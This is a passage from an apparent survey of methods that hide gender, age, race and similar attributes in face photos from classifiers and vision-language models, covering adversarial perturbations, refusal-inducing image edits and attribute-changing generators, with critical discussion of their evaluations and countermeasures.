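| Male | 87.70% | 3.89% | 80.36% | 0% |
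| Smiling | 64.59% | 0.02% | 75.34% | 0.10% |
| Attractive | 89.31% | 0.28% | 71.59% | 0.41% |

In another test on CelebA, they changed the same three attributes while keeping heavy makeup and high cheekbones. The scores for the three attributes reversed, and those for the other two changed little.

For identity, they used two smaller collections. MUCT contains webcam photos of 276 people, and LFWcrop contains cropped faces from the web, from which they took 6,000 pairs. They hid gender while holding identity fixed according to one recognition network, OpenFace. Recognition accuracy changed little, both for OpenFace and for VGGFace, which they had not used in hiding gender.

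In the attribute experiments, the team computed each perturbation on the same classifier that it then tested, so the results don't measure whether the perturbations transfer to other classifiers. The perturbed photos also made the classifier almost always wrong, and a classifier like that can still reveal the attribute. On MUCT, it originally got the gender right in 3,367 of 3,706 photos (90.9%), and after the perturbation it got every one wrong. Anyone who knew that the tool had processed the photos could reverse each answer and be right 100% of the time, which is better than the classifier did on the originals. To hide a yes-or-no attribute from such an attacker, a tool has to bring accuracy down to 50% rather than to zero.

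### Limiting the noise

People will not want to post a photo if the perturbation is visible. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2024), in *Facial soft-biometrics obfuscation through adversarial attacks*, therefore modified four well-known attacks to limit both the average noise in an image and the largest change to any pixel. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W (Carlini and Wagner). DeepFool looks for the shortest route across the classifier's decision boundary. C&W, on which Chhabra's team modelled their attribute term, balances the size of the change against its effect. The modified attacks hid gender, age and ethnicity from three networks (VGG16, SENet and MobileNetV3) and took at most four seconds per image. They worked both when the researchers knew the target network and in a black-box setting.

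Carletti's team also tested three countermeasures that the classifier's owner could use. One is adversarial training, in which the owner trains the classifier on perturbed photos with their correct labels. The other two are meant to remove the perturbation by passing each photo through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. All three only partly restored the classifier's accuracy on perturbed photos and substantially reduced it on ordinary ones. The team concluded that the countermeasures are not worthwhile for the owner.

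That conclusion assumes an opponent who uses one classifier for everything. A company could keep its usual classifier for most photos and also run a hardened one on any that seem altered. The hardened one would still have limits. Mądry's team used adversarial training to build a network that was unusually resistant for its time, but under their strongest attack it classified only 46% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

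### How Invisible-Face works

*Invisible-Face* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed for photos shared on social media, where the defender doesn't know which classifier a scraper will use. It is meant for platforms to apply before publishing photos, though users could in principle apply it themselves. It changes only part of the face, because changes elsewhere would spoil the picture for little benefit.

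To choose that part, the tool looks for the smallest rectangle that still shows enough for classifiers to predict every protected attribute. It scores each candidate by adding its area to the average difference between the classifiers' predictions from the rectangle alone and from the whole face. Lower scores are better. The search starts with a large rectangle centred on a point on the eyes, nose or mouth, and moves the corner from one facial landmark to the next, towards the centre.

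The tool searches by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse rectangle to avoid getting stuck on the first decent one. The chance of accepting it is e^(−δ/T), where δ is the increase in the score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls by 5% at each step. At the start, the tool accepts a rectangle that is worse by 0.5 about 95% of the time. After about 90 steps, when the temperature has fallen to 0.1, it does so less than 1% of the time.

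A generative adversarial network then produces a perturbation for the chosen region. Yang and colleagues argue that a generator makes more natural images than FGSM or PGD but is worse at finding the direction that misleads the classifier. They therefore add a small gradient step, weighted by 0.03, to the generator's output.

This step has to work on classifiers that the tool has never seen, but a gradient taken from one surrogate at one image partly reflects the quirks of that surrogate. To reduce this effect, the tool averages the gradients from ten slightly altered copies of the photo. It does this separately for each attribute, scales the averages so that no attribute dominates, adds them to the gradients from the original photo and keeps only the sign of the result.

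The training loss also penalises large changes, unnatural texture and any loss of the photo's meaning. It has no term for identity, so unlike Chhabra's method, the tool is not trained to keep the face recognisable to a matcher.

The last component is meant to help the perturbation withstand attempts to remove it. During training, an encoder-decoder network tries to clean each protected image at a randomly varying strength, and the generator has to mislead the classifiers both before and after cleaning. Leaving out either this component or the gradient step significantly reduced performance.

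### Measuring success on several attributes at once

Yang and colleagues count a photo as protected only if the classifiers get every chosen attribute wrong. For example, a photo fails if the classifiers get gender and age wrong but race right. The multi-attribute obfuscation success rate (MOSR) is the proportion of photos that pass. A tool that hides each of three attributes in 90% of photos, with independent failures, has a MOSR of about 73%.

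This is partly why the eight de-identification tools mentioned earlier scored below 3%. They were designed only to hide identity, but the test required them to make the classifiers misread all the attributes at once.

In other respects, MOSR can overstate how well a tool hides attributes. The team sorted ages into 20-year bands, so moving a 39-year-old into the band that starts at 40 would count as a complete error. A high MOSR also doesn't mean that an attacker has learned nothing. If a tool destroyed all the information, a classifier guessing at random among two genders, five races and five age bands would get all three wrong in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of photos. At a MOSR of 90%, the classifier is wrong far more often than that, so its errors carry information about the true attributes.

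Yang's team discuss the risk that an attacker will reverse the classifier's answers. They note that age and race have several possible values, so a wrong answer rules out only one of them. This is true, but gender has two values in their data, and all ten attributes in their largest test are yes-or-no labels. They add that the tool lowers the classifier's confidence and that reversal is harder for an attacker who has no access to the model. But a scraper normally has its own classifier. If the protection tool is public, the scraper can run it on labelled photos and see how often the classifier's answers are reversed.

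### Results on known and unknown classifiers

Nearly every method did well when it could use the target classifier itself. The tests covered gender, age and race on UTKFace, a collection of about 20,000 faces, with six networks. On VGG-16, the largest of the six with about 138 million parameters, most methods lost about 20% of their MOSR, while Invisible-Face lost much less. Its images also scored about 24% higher on average than those of the other methods on two standard measures of similarity to the original photo.

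The number of hidden attributes mattered less than one might expect. On CelebA, the team hid between one and ten attributes, including black hair, blond hair, eyeglasses, makeup and beards, and MOSR stayed above 86% even with all ten. If failures were independent, an MOSR of 86% with ten attributes would require a success rate of about 98.5% on each.

However, hiding ten labels at once can leave traces. A brown-haired man's correct labels are "no" for both black hair and blond hair. To hide them, the tool must change the classifier's output to "yes" for both, and a face labelled as having black and blond hair is an obvious sign of tampering.

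The methods differed more clearly when the team computed perturbations on one of the six networks and tested them on the other five. MOSR fell by an average of 17.2% for Invisible-Face. It fell by between 50% and 62.5% for Fawkes, LowKey and TIP-IM, three tools designed against face recognition that the team had adapted to attributes, and by more than 60% for other perturbation methods.

Earlier work had already shown that adversarial images are less effective against networks they weren't computed on. Goodfellow's team found that adversarial digits made a network wrong 89.4% of the time when computed on that network, but 40.9% of the time when computed on another. All six of Yang's networks are convolutional, so the perturbations might lose more of their effect against a scraper that uses a different kind of model.

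The most realistic test used the commercial face services of Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Face++, whose models the team could not inspect. The team tried to hide gender, age and facial expression in about 6,000 photos from the web and existing collections. Invisible-Face had only moderate success, although it beat the other perturbation methods built to anonymise faces. FGSM, PGD and Chhabra's method, which the team reimplemented from Chhabra's paper, did much worse.

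Collaborative Diffusion, a face-editing method that redraws the face, hid the most. PrivacyNet also did well because it doesn't depend on a particular classifier. But editing methods change the picture heavily, and 30 volunteers who rated the results mostly thought them unsuitable for social media.

Yang and colleagues therefore rank the methods by the harmonic mean of MOSR and naturalness. Invisible-Face had the highest combined score on all four services, from 0.59 to 0.66. Since naturalness can't exceed 1, its MOSR must have been at least 42% on the service with the lowest score and at least 49% on the one with the highest. The combined score gives naturalness as much weight as hiding the attributes, so MOSR alone is a better measure for someone who needs them hidden, and the editing method had the highest MOSR.

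The tool takes about 1.45 seconds per photo on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and searching for the region takes up 1.15 seconds of that. This is fast enough for uploading a picture but too slow for a video call.

To speed it up, the team suggests training a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images. Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021) built one against face recognition in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*. It defeated more than 85% of recognition attempts, but they also demonstrated an effective countermeasure. Their other method lays a blend of other pictures over the photo and uses a secret key to give each image a different pattern.

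Some researchers avoid choosing an attribute classifier to attack. *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy With Mutual Information Based Image* (2024) describes a one-step variant of FGSM based on mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity contains about another. The method alters the image so that the template computed from it contains less information about soft biometrics.

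### Removing the perturbation

An attacker who suspects that a photo carries a perturbation can try to remove it before classifying the photo. In the strongest test by Yang and colleagues, the attacker trained three denoising networks on pairs of protected and unprotected photos, and MOSR fell by only about 10%. The team credits the tool's training, which simulated cleaning, and the fine grain of the perturbation, which makes it hard for a denoiser to learn.

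The other tests came from PrivacyProber, a set of attacks on attribute protection. Inpainting, which erases parts of an image and uses a model to fill them in from the surroundings, reduced MOSR the most, to 69.7%. Rebuilding the image from its basic structure reduced it to 83.9%. Removing the background had a limited effect because the perturbation is on the face.

After inpainting, the classifiers correctly read at least one attribute in 30.3% of photos. MOSR doesn't measure how many attributes the attacker recovered in each photo, or whether the attacker recovered gender more often than age.

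In each of these tests the attacker cleaned the photo and then applied an attribute classifier. The team did not report training a new classifier on protected photos with their true labels, which is the attack needed to measure leakage. An attacker with the before-and-after pairs that the team assumed, and with labels for the originals, could train one without removing the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in their survey of protective perturbations. Most designers had tested their tools against opponents who adapted weakly or not at all, and the survey found that claims of protection failed most often against informed opponents.

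The defender also has to act first. Once the woman has posted her portrait, she can't update the perturbation in copies that others have saved, but a scraper can try new classifiers on them for years.

### What people can still see

Yang and colleagues accept that a person looking at a protected photo can still see attributes such as gender. Hair colour and glasses also remain visible. Rajabi and colleagues likewise do not try to protect photos from human viewers, because users want to browse and recognise their own pictures. A perturbation therefore does not protect users from an acquaintance, stalker or employer who looks at their profile.

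Pixel perturbations can only hinder automated reading on a large scale. Yang's team are concerned about companies and political campaigns that classify millions of faces to target advertising or study the make-up of a group. Paying people to label that many photos would cost far more than running a classifier, so an attribute that only humans can read is still much harder to collect in bulk. The protection doesn't have to be perfect, since errors in a large share of the labels would already make the profiles less useful. However, the errors would have to be unpredictable to the collector, because a consistent reversal is easy to correct.

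The woman also has to control the photo before anyone else gets it. Shoppers can't alter the pictures a shop's camera takes, though Yang's team suggest shops that analyse customers' faces as another use for the tool.

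## Pixel perturbations against vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in free text. The tools in the previous section push a classifier's score from one label to another, such as from "glasses" to "no glasses". A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels. It generates its answer one word at a time and can reveal age in different words, such as "young", "in her thirties" or "college-aged".

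The prompt doesn't have to mention the attribute either. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to describe an image, which can return "a young Asian woman with brown eyes sitting on a park bench". That answer discloses age, ethnicity, gender and eye colour, though the user asked for none of them. The attacker needs no labelled faces or training, so anyone with access to a model can do this to any photo.

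Vision-language models infer some personal attributes more accurately than others. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared six models on a synthetic benchmark, with text alone and with text and images. Adding the images raised the average score for age from 7.19 to 43.99, and several models exceeded 95% accuracy for sex. No model scored above 6 for income, which a picture shows less directly.

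Developers train some models to refuse direct questions about a person's race or age, but refusal rates vary widely. In tests by Xing and colleagues on unprotected photos, InternVL3 refused 53.7% of such questions, Qwen2.5-VL 9.0% and LLaVA-1.5 2.8%. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A defence therefore has to keep attributes out of ordinary descriptions and make the model refuse when somebody asks about them directly.

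### How PrivMark works

PrivMark changes only the photo. The user, or a tool acting for her, computes the perturbation on an open model and posts the result. She cannot control which model will later process the photo or with what prompt.

Pixel perturbations rely on the way vision-language models process images. An image encoder cuts the photo into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network then converts those lists into tokens, the format in which the language part of the model receives words. The language part processes the image tokens and the prompt together in a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A change to the pixels can therefore alter the activations that determine the answer.

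The first step is to collect pairs of answers that differ only in whether they disclose an attribute. For descriptions, "A person sitting on a park bench" might be paired with "a young Asian woman with brown eyes sitting on a park bench". For direct questions, a refusal is paired with an answer that complies. Safe-LLaVA, a cleaned-up set of training data, supplied 4,397 description pairs and 4,526 refusal pairs.

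Next, the team runs both answers through the model, records the activations at three or four layers, and subtracts the disclosing answer's activations from the other's. It then averages these differences over thousands of pairs. Whatever the two answers share, such as the bench, cancels out, leaving a direction in activation space that leads from answers with the attribute to answers without it.

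The description pairs and the refusal pairs give two different directions, and in all three models the two are nearly perpendicular. A push along one hardly moves the activations along the other, so the perturbation has to produce both. The loss for each direction is

L(δ) = −Σ_ℓ (1/|T|) Σ_t cos(ΔH_ℓ,t, v_ℓ)

Here δ is the perturbation, ℓ a layer, t a token position and T the set of positions included in the loss. ΔH is the change δ causes in the activation at that layer and position, and v is the direction from the previous step. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the change points along v, so lowering the loss turns the change towards v. For descriptions, T runs from the first image token to the end of the prompt. For refusals, it contains only the last token, whose activation determines the first word of the answer.

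A second term penalises any part of the change perpendicular to v, because that part could interfere with the other direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, v pointed along the first, and the perturbation changed the first by 3 and the second by 4. The cosine between the change and v would be 3/5, or 0.6, and the perpendicular part, 4, would add its square, 16, to the penalty before weighting.

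The tool minimises the sum of the terms for both directions with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which takes 12 to 15 seconds per photo on a server graphics card. It can change each pixel value by up to 26/255, about a tenth of the full brightness range, while most other methods in this section stay between 6/255 and 16/255.

The optimisation starts from a pattern drawn by a small generator. Xing's team found that the generator draws almost the same pattern for every photo, with 93.6% of its energy in one shared direction. Starting from zero instead lowered suppression and refusal rates by 4 to 8 points. If much of the shared pattern remains after the 100 optimisation steps, an attacker could perhaps estimate it from many protected photos and subtract it. The team did not test this attack.

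### Results on the models used to compute the perturbation

The team built the benchmark BioleakBench from 400 photos of people. Each photo comes with three requests for a description and one direct question about age, gender, race, eye colour or weight, for 1,600 photo-question pairs in total. Descriptions are scored by suppression rate, the percentage fall in the number of words that disclose an attribute. To measure the damage to other uses, the team also applied the protection to photos in OK-VQA, a set of non-biometric questions about images.

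| Model | Attribute words removed from descriptions | OK-VQA accuracy, original photos | OK-VQA accuracy, photos protected for descriptions | Direct questions refused, original photos | Direct questions refused, protected photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.8% | 62.3% | 47.6% | 2.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.4% | 63.1% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 56.7% |
| InternVL3 | 85.9% | 60.6% | 45.5% | 53.7% | 85.7% |

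Along with the gain on descriptions, the model lost between a fifth and a quarter of its accuracy on ordinary questions. The refusal perturbation reduced accuracy less, to between 51.9% and 58.1%.

These figures come from two separate perturbations, one for descriptions and one for refusals. Someone posting a portrait can't know which kind of prompt a stranger will use, so the combined perturbation matters more, but it is weaker. On LLaVA-1.5 it removed 47.8% of attribute words and made the model refuse 53.2% of direct questions, with OK-VQA accuracy at 43.6%. On Qwen2.5-VL the three figures were 58.8%, 43.7% and 40.3%. The team reported no combined result for InternVL3, the model that gave the 85.9% figure.

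The suppression rate also overstates the protection, because it counts words rather than disclosures. If a description uses "a woman" once and "she" or "her" four times, and the description of the protected photo uses only "a woman", suppression is 80% although the gender is still disclosed. In one of the team's examples, "an older man" became "a person", but the description later used "he" and "his". Word lists can also miss indirect phrases such as "in her thirties". When the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, count disclosures instead, suppression on InternVL3 was 77.6%.

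On LLaVA-1.5, PrivMark removed 71.9% of references to race but only 23.3% of references to gender. The team's explanation is that someone writing a description in English can hardly avoid choosing between "he" and "she" but can easily leave out eye colour. This fits LLaVA-1.5 better than the other two models, where references to age were the hardest to remove from descriptions.

BioleakBench does not include people's true age or gender. It measures whether the model's answer gives an attribute, not whether that attribute is correct, so its results do not directly measure leakage as defined earlier, the accuracy of the strongest attacker. PrivMark steers the model's answer away from an attribute that may still be clearly recognizable in the photo.

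### Unseen models, compression and attackers who adapt

To test transfer, Xing and colleagues computed description perturbations on LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL and applied each set unchanged to seven other models. They compared the results with random noise of the same maximum size. The figures below are suppression rates.

| Model that described the photo | Random noise | PrivMark, computed on LLaVA-1.5 | PrivMark, computed on Qwen2.5-VL |
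|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 7.0% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 11.6% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| GLM-4V | 13.5% | 37.7% | 26.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.5% | – | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.9% | 56.6% | – |
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |

PrivMark beat random noise in all fourteen combinations, by 2.3 to 36.6 points, so random noise alone does not explain its effect. But it gives little absolute protection on most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash still produced about 94% of the attribute words it had produced for the original photos. On Qwen2.5-VL, noise alone accounted for most of the effect.

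The only commercial models in the test were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which were old by the time the paper appeared in November 2026. The results for them apply only to the versions running at the time, since a company can replace the model behind a product name.

The team traces the loss to the image encoder. The directions are similar across related models (the cosine between those of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 stayed above 0.7), but their encoders turn the same pixels into different activations. As a next step, the team suggests computing one perturbation against several encoders at once, which might help.

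Ordinary handling of the photo, such as JPEG compression, also weakens the protection. On LLaVA-1.5, mild compression (quality 90) reduced the refusal rate from 72.7% to 44.8%. At quality 50, the refusal rate fell to 23.7% and suppression halved. The paper treats quality 50 as a deliberate attack because it visibly damages the photo, but a scraper collecting ages and genders has little reason to care about that damage.

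The paper leaves open what happens when an attacker knows the perturbation and optimises against it. The team warns that presenting PrivMark to users as a privacy guarantee would overstate what the experiments measured. The team also did not fine-tune a model on protected photos with known attributes, the kind of training that let FaceLinkGen recover identities from photos protected by other tools.

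PrivMark is also a poor choice for people who still want face matchers to recognise them. The average similarity between face embeddings of the original and protected photos was 0.50, against 0.75 for random noise of the same size. A face detector missed 32.6% of the faces in protected photos and 28.3% in photos with random noise, so a change of 26/255 is strong enough to disrupt detection even when it is random.

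### Making the model refuse

*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ImageProtector, a tool that makes the model refuse every question about a photo. The user picks a refusal sentence and a set of likely questions, and the tool searches for the perturbation that makes the model most likely to answer each question with that sentence. The model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

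The team tested ImageProtector on six open-weight models, computing each perturbation on the same model that then processed the photo. With perturbations trained on 50 general questions, the models refused 86% of questions about the images on average, and 90% for photos from CelebA. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 92% to 3% on LLaVA-1.5. A user who wants no machine to analyse her photo would want this drop, but she also loses automatic captions and photo search. While the image is in the conversation, the model mostly refuses even general knowledge questions.

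An attacker can easily remove the protection. A small amount of random noise (a standard deviation of 0.02) reduced refusals from over 90% to nearly zero, and accuracy on unprotected images with the same noise was still about 80%. DiffPure, which cleans an image with a diffusion model, cut refusals to below 20% in one step, with accuracy at 82%. Shao's team considers these countermeasures inadequate because they make the model less accurate. That loss would hardly deter a scraper, which can tell from the refusals which photos are protected and add noise only to those.

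ImageProtector needs access to the target model's internals, and its evaluation excluded closed commercial models. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues, however, perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5 transferred to GPT-4o. They removed more attribute words than PrivMark (29.5% versus 20.3%) but also reduced OK-VQA accuracy more, from 73.4% to 51.8%, compared with 62.9% for PrivMark.

Two other methods try to block only private questions. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss with two parts. One raises the probability of replies such as "Unknown" to private questions, and the other lowers it for ordinary questions. Across three models, the share of private questions answered fell from 77–94% to 14–25%, while the models still answered 89–95% of ordinary ones. On BLIP-2, leaving out the second part of the loss reduced answers to ordinary questions from 90.5%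 to 74.8% and barely improved privacy.

The team's benchmark, VPI-COCO, contains 522 everyday photos with 2,709 private and 4,149 ordinary questions. It covers eight attributes, including income, occupation and health, but its questions about age and sex come only with photos that contain no people, so a model has to infer the owner's age or sex from a room or belongings. The results therefore can't show whether the method stops a model from reading age or gender from a face. The perturbations also hardly worked on models other than the one used to produce them.

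*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) requires answers to ordinary questions to stay nearly the same as for the original image. This is stricter than the method of Fan and colleagues, which only discourages refusals and would allow a wrong answer. Bai, Ren and colleagues produce their prompt-adapted images, called ProAda, through an optimisation that alternates between private questions, which should produce "Unknown", and ordinary ones.

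ProAda also trains the image against harder versions of the private questions. At intervals during training, it shifts the numbers that represent a question in the direction that makes a refusal less likely, and a simple classifier rejects the shift if the question no longer counts as private. In a version that trained equally often on private and ordinary questions, removing this step lowered the success rate on private questions from 80.6% to 65.0%.

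The default version trains on private questions nine times as often as on ordinary ones. On BLIP-2, it produced "Unknown" for 93.0% of private questions and kept 92.4% of ordinary answers, although the optimisation used only 5% of the ordinary questions and 20% of the private ones. The private questions cover 24 categories, many of them about documents such as passports, driving licences and credit cards, so the 93.0% average covers far more than faces. These results did not carry over to other models. On InstructBLIP, the perturbation changed 53.8% of private answers but produced "Unknown" in only 9.6% of cases, and on LLaVA-1.5 it changed only 10.4%.

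### Hiding a region or replacing the scene

VIP, by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), hides a marked rectangle from the model and leaves the rest of the photo readable. Image encoders use attention, where each patch of the image gathers information from other patches according to a set of weights. VIP lowers the weights on patches in the rectangle and reduces the information those patches can pass on. It needs only the image encoder, not the language part of the model.

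The tests of VIP used 1,000 ImageNet photos of objects and animals, all of which the models had identified correctly. After the perturbation, LLaVA detected the object in 1.7% of cases, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%. The main tests put no limit on the size of the perturbation, which could be visible on plain backgrounds. With a limit of 20/255, detection rose to 30.8% for BLIP-2 and 39.6% for InstructBLIP.

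Hiding a rectangular region suits a hat or glasses better than gender or ethnicity, whose signs are spread across the whole face and body. When Xing and colleagues applied VIP to their photos of people, it removed 98% to 99% of attribute words from the descriptions, but also almost everything else, because the people filled most of the picture. With VIP applied, LLaVA-1.5 refused only 3.4% of direct questions and kept stating ages and genders for people it could no longer detect. The benchmark can't measure how many of those answers were right.

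*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CloakDiff, which changes how a model interprets the whole picture. A diffusion model redraws the photo so that the image encoder CLIP gives it an embedding close to that of an unrelated target image, while a separate loss term preserves the layout. A second network then hides the original inside the result so that the user can restore it later.

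The method targets a widely used encoder rather than one particular model, so the team could test it on nine models without access to their internals. On a set of photos with questions about personal attributes, the score for sex fell from 0.42 to 0.28 on Qwen2.5 and from 0.32 to 0.14 on LLaVA. Guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, so the unprotected photos were already hard for the models, and the results are weak evidence of how well the method would protect a clear portrait.

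The reversibility creates a weakness that the paper does not discuss. Recovering the original photo requires only the protected photo and the trained network, with no secret key, so any attacker who obtains the network can undo the protection. This violates Kerckhoffs's principle.

The methods differ widely in how much they alter the photo and how long they take, though the teams used different hardware.

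| Method | Intended effect on the model's answers | Largest change to a pixel value | Time per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivMark | No attributes in descriptions, refusal of direct questions | 26/255 | 12–15 seconds |
| ImageProtector | Refusal of every question | 8/255 | 10–46 minutes |
| Method of Fan and colleagues | Refusal of private questions | 6/255 | – |
| ProAda | "Unknown" to private questions, other answers unchanged | 16/255 | – |
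| VIP | No information about a marked region | No limit in the main tests | 1–4 minutes |
| CloakDiff | A wrong description of the whole scene | No fixed limit | 9–19 seconds |

### Changing the model or the evidence

Safe-LLaVA alters the model. It takes the entries in LLaVA's standard training data that mention age, gender, race, eye colour or weight, and rewrites the answers without those details or replaces them with refusals. A model trained on the cleaned data should disclose less about any photo, including old photos and those of people who have never heard of protection tools. But as Xing and colleagues point out, only someone who controls the model's weights and training data can do this, and it changes the model for every user at once. It also doesn't protect against a scraper who downloads a different model.

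*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) changes the visible content of the photo instead of adding a hidden pattern. It identifies the visual clues that support an inference, lets the user choose which ones to edit, and then checks whether a model can still make the inference, repeating the process if necessary. In its evaluation, the protected images were preferred in 70.7% of responses. Because the edit removes the clue for people and machines alike, it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model's encoder. This is easiest for a street sign or a poster in the background, while removing the signs of gender or age from a portrait would require redrawing the face.

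## Generators that redraw hair, nose and other attributes

A generator takes a photo and outputs a new one, with no limit on how much any pixel can change. It can smooth skin, add a beard or darken hair, which affects any classifier that relies on those features, including classifiers the designer has never seen. These changes can also make the person harder for face matchers and friends to recognize, so designers have to decide how much of the original face to keep.

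### Semi-adversarial networks

Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, built a generator that hides gender while a face matcher can still recognise the person. The generator is an autoencoder trained with two fixed networks, a gender classifier and the VGG-Face recognition network. Its training goal is to make the gender classifier fail while VGG-Face still recognises the person. The design is "semi-adversarial" because the autoencoder is trained against only one of the two networks. After training, the team uses the autoencoder alone.

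The autoencoder works in greyscale. It takes a photo and a gender prototype, the average of all the male or all the female faces in the CelebA training set. It rebuilds each photo once with the prototype of the person's own gender and once with the opposite one. The opposite-gender version is meant to hide gender.

The general form of the loss is

J = λ_D J_D + λ_G J_G + λ_M J_M

J_D measures how much the pixels of the rebuilt photo differ from the original, J_G covers gender and J_M covers matching. The λ values are weights. The team first trained with J_D alone, until the autoencoder could reproduce a face. They then continued with the other two terms, weighted equally:

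J_G = S(y, f(X_same)) + S(1 − y, f(X_opp))

J_M = ‖R(X_same) − R(X)‖²

Here y is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, f is the classifier's probability of "male", and R is the list of 2,622 numbers that VGG-Face computes from an image. S is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. Suppose the classifier gives a woman's same-gender version a 10% probability of "male" and her opposite-gender version 30%. The first part of J_G is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and the second is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, so training mostly pushes the opposite-gender version towards "male". Without this pairing of same-gender and opposite-gender versions, the autoencoder learned changes that worked only on the training classifier.

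J_M covers only the same-gender version, so nothing in the loss directly forces the opposite-gender version to match the person, and it matches less well. The team tested the method with a commercial gender classifier and a commercial matcher, neither of which was used in training. For comparison, they ran the face-mixing method of Othman and Ross. The match rates below are at a false match rate of 1%.

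| Photo collection | Gender errors, original photos | Gender errors, semi-adversarial network | Gender errors, face mixing | True match rate, original photos | True match rate, semi-adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.2% | 13.6% | 42.4% | – | – |
| MUCT | 5.1% | 25.4% | 53.9% | 99.88% | 98.44% |
| LFW | 2.8% | 18.8% | 46.1% | 90.29% | 83.45% |
| AR-face | 9.3% | 26.9% | 40.6% | 94.97% | 90.81% |

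The network built by Mirjalili and colleagues mostly preserved recognition, but the commercial gender classifier was still right for 81% of the altered LFW photos. Face mixing misled the classifier far more often, but it damaged recognition so badly that the researchers considered the resulting faces de-identified.

IntraFace, a research classifier, did much worse, with its error rate on LFW rising from 33.4% to 72.5%. Reversing its answers would therefore have given 72.5% accuracy, higher than the 66.6% it achieved on the original photos.

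### Five networks instead of one

*Gender Privacy* extended the test to nine unseen gender classifiers, and the original network did not mislead all of them. The paper also notes that a person may still be able to tell gender from the network's outputs, in which case some classifier could in principle do the same.

To fix this, they trained an ensemble of five semi-adversarial networks, each against a different gender classifier. If the classifiers made the same mistakes, the networks would learn much the same changes, so the team varied the classifiers' starting weights and training data. In the version they chose, each classifier's data included a different random tenth of CelebA's photos of black people, copied 40 times. This lowered the classifiers' average error from 6.33% to 5.55% on MORPH, where 77% of the faces are labelled black, and made their mistakes less alike.

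The team also replaced the two prototypes with eight, one for each combination of gender, two age groups and two races. For example, the network combines a young white woman's photo with the average face of young white men, to change her apparent age and race as little as possible.

Each of the nine classifiers was less accurate on at least one of the five outputs than on the originals, but some outputs made a classifier more accurate. A user can't pick the best output without knowing which classifier the attacker will use, so the team suggests choosing one of the five at random. In most cases this misled the classifiers more than the single network did, and it left matching intact. A random choice also makes reversing the classifier's answers less useful, because the attacker doesn't know whether the answer for a given photo is wrong.

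All nine classifiers were trained on ordinary photos, so the test doesn't measure leakage. An attacker could run the five networks on labelled faces and train a classifier on the outputs, but the team did not try this.

### PrivacyNet and combinations of attributes

PrivacyNet extends the method to gender, race and age, and the user chooses which of them to change. Gender and race can each stay or flip, and age can stay or move to one of three groups (up to 30, 31 to 45, and over 45). That makes 16 combinations, one of which leaves everything as it was, so the generator can produce up to 15 altered versions of a photo. It works in colour and is part of a generative adversarial network. The generator's loss is

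L = L_src + 4 L_attr + 4 L_m + 4 L_rec

L_src falls as the discriminator becomes more likely to classify the output as a real photo. L_attr is the negative logarithm of the probability that an attribute classifier gives to the chosen labels. L_m is the squared distance between the VGG-Face features of the original and the output. L_rec sums the pixel differences between the original photo and the image the generator produces when it converts its output back to the original labels. This loss discourages the generator from discarding parts of the face unrelated to the chosen attributes.

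Mirjalili and colleagues tested PrivacyNet on commercial and research software that had not been used in training. When PrivacyNet changed the apparent gender of faces, the equal error rate of the commercial gender classifier rose to between 20% and 40%. The rates for two research classifiers exceeded 60%, so an attacker could get more right answers by reversing their output. The equal error rate for race rose from about 1% to about 20% on two datasets and about 10% on two others. The race result covers only two labels, "Caucasian" and "African descent", because the training data contained too few people from other groups.

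The age estimator was normally off by about 5 years. Setting PrivacyNet to produce the oldest age group increased this error to about 15 years on four collections and 20 on a fifth, while setting it to the middle group made almost no difference. Three face matchers that were not used to train PrivacyNet matched all 15 altered versions nearly as well as the originals.

The altered photos can contain visible artefacts, and the team left the effect on human viewers for later work. A version trained without L_m produced more realistic faces and changed the gender classifiers' answers more, but matching declined severely. The matcher therefore uses some of the same features that make a face look male or female, as expected from the overlap between identity and fixed attributes.

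### Make-up and reversible edits

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy preservation through makeup transfer for facial feature obfuscation*, argue that adversarial perturbations often spoil the picture and make the person harder to recognise. They instead propose MTO-GAN, a generative adversarial network that hides sensitive attributes by transferring make-up to the face. The change is visible, but it is one that people already make to their own faces. Make-up can alter the apparent texture of the skin and the colour of the lips and eyes without altering the shape of the face. However, make-up is also one of the attributes that classifiers detect, and CelebA has labels for heavy make-up and lipstick. A man who would not normally wear either may also not want to post the result.

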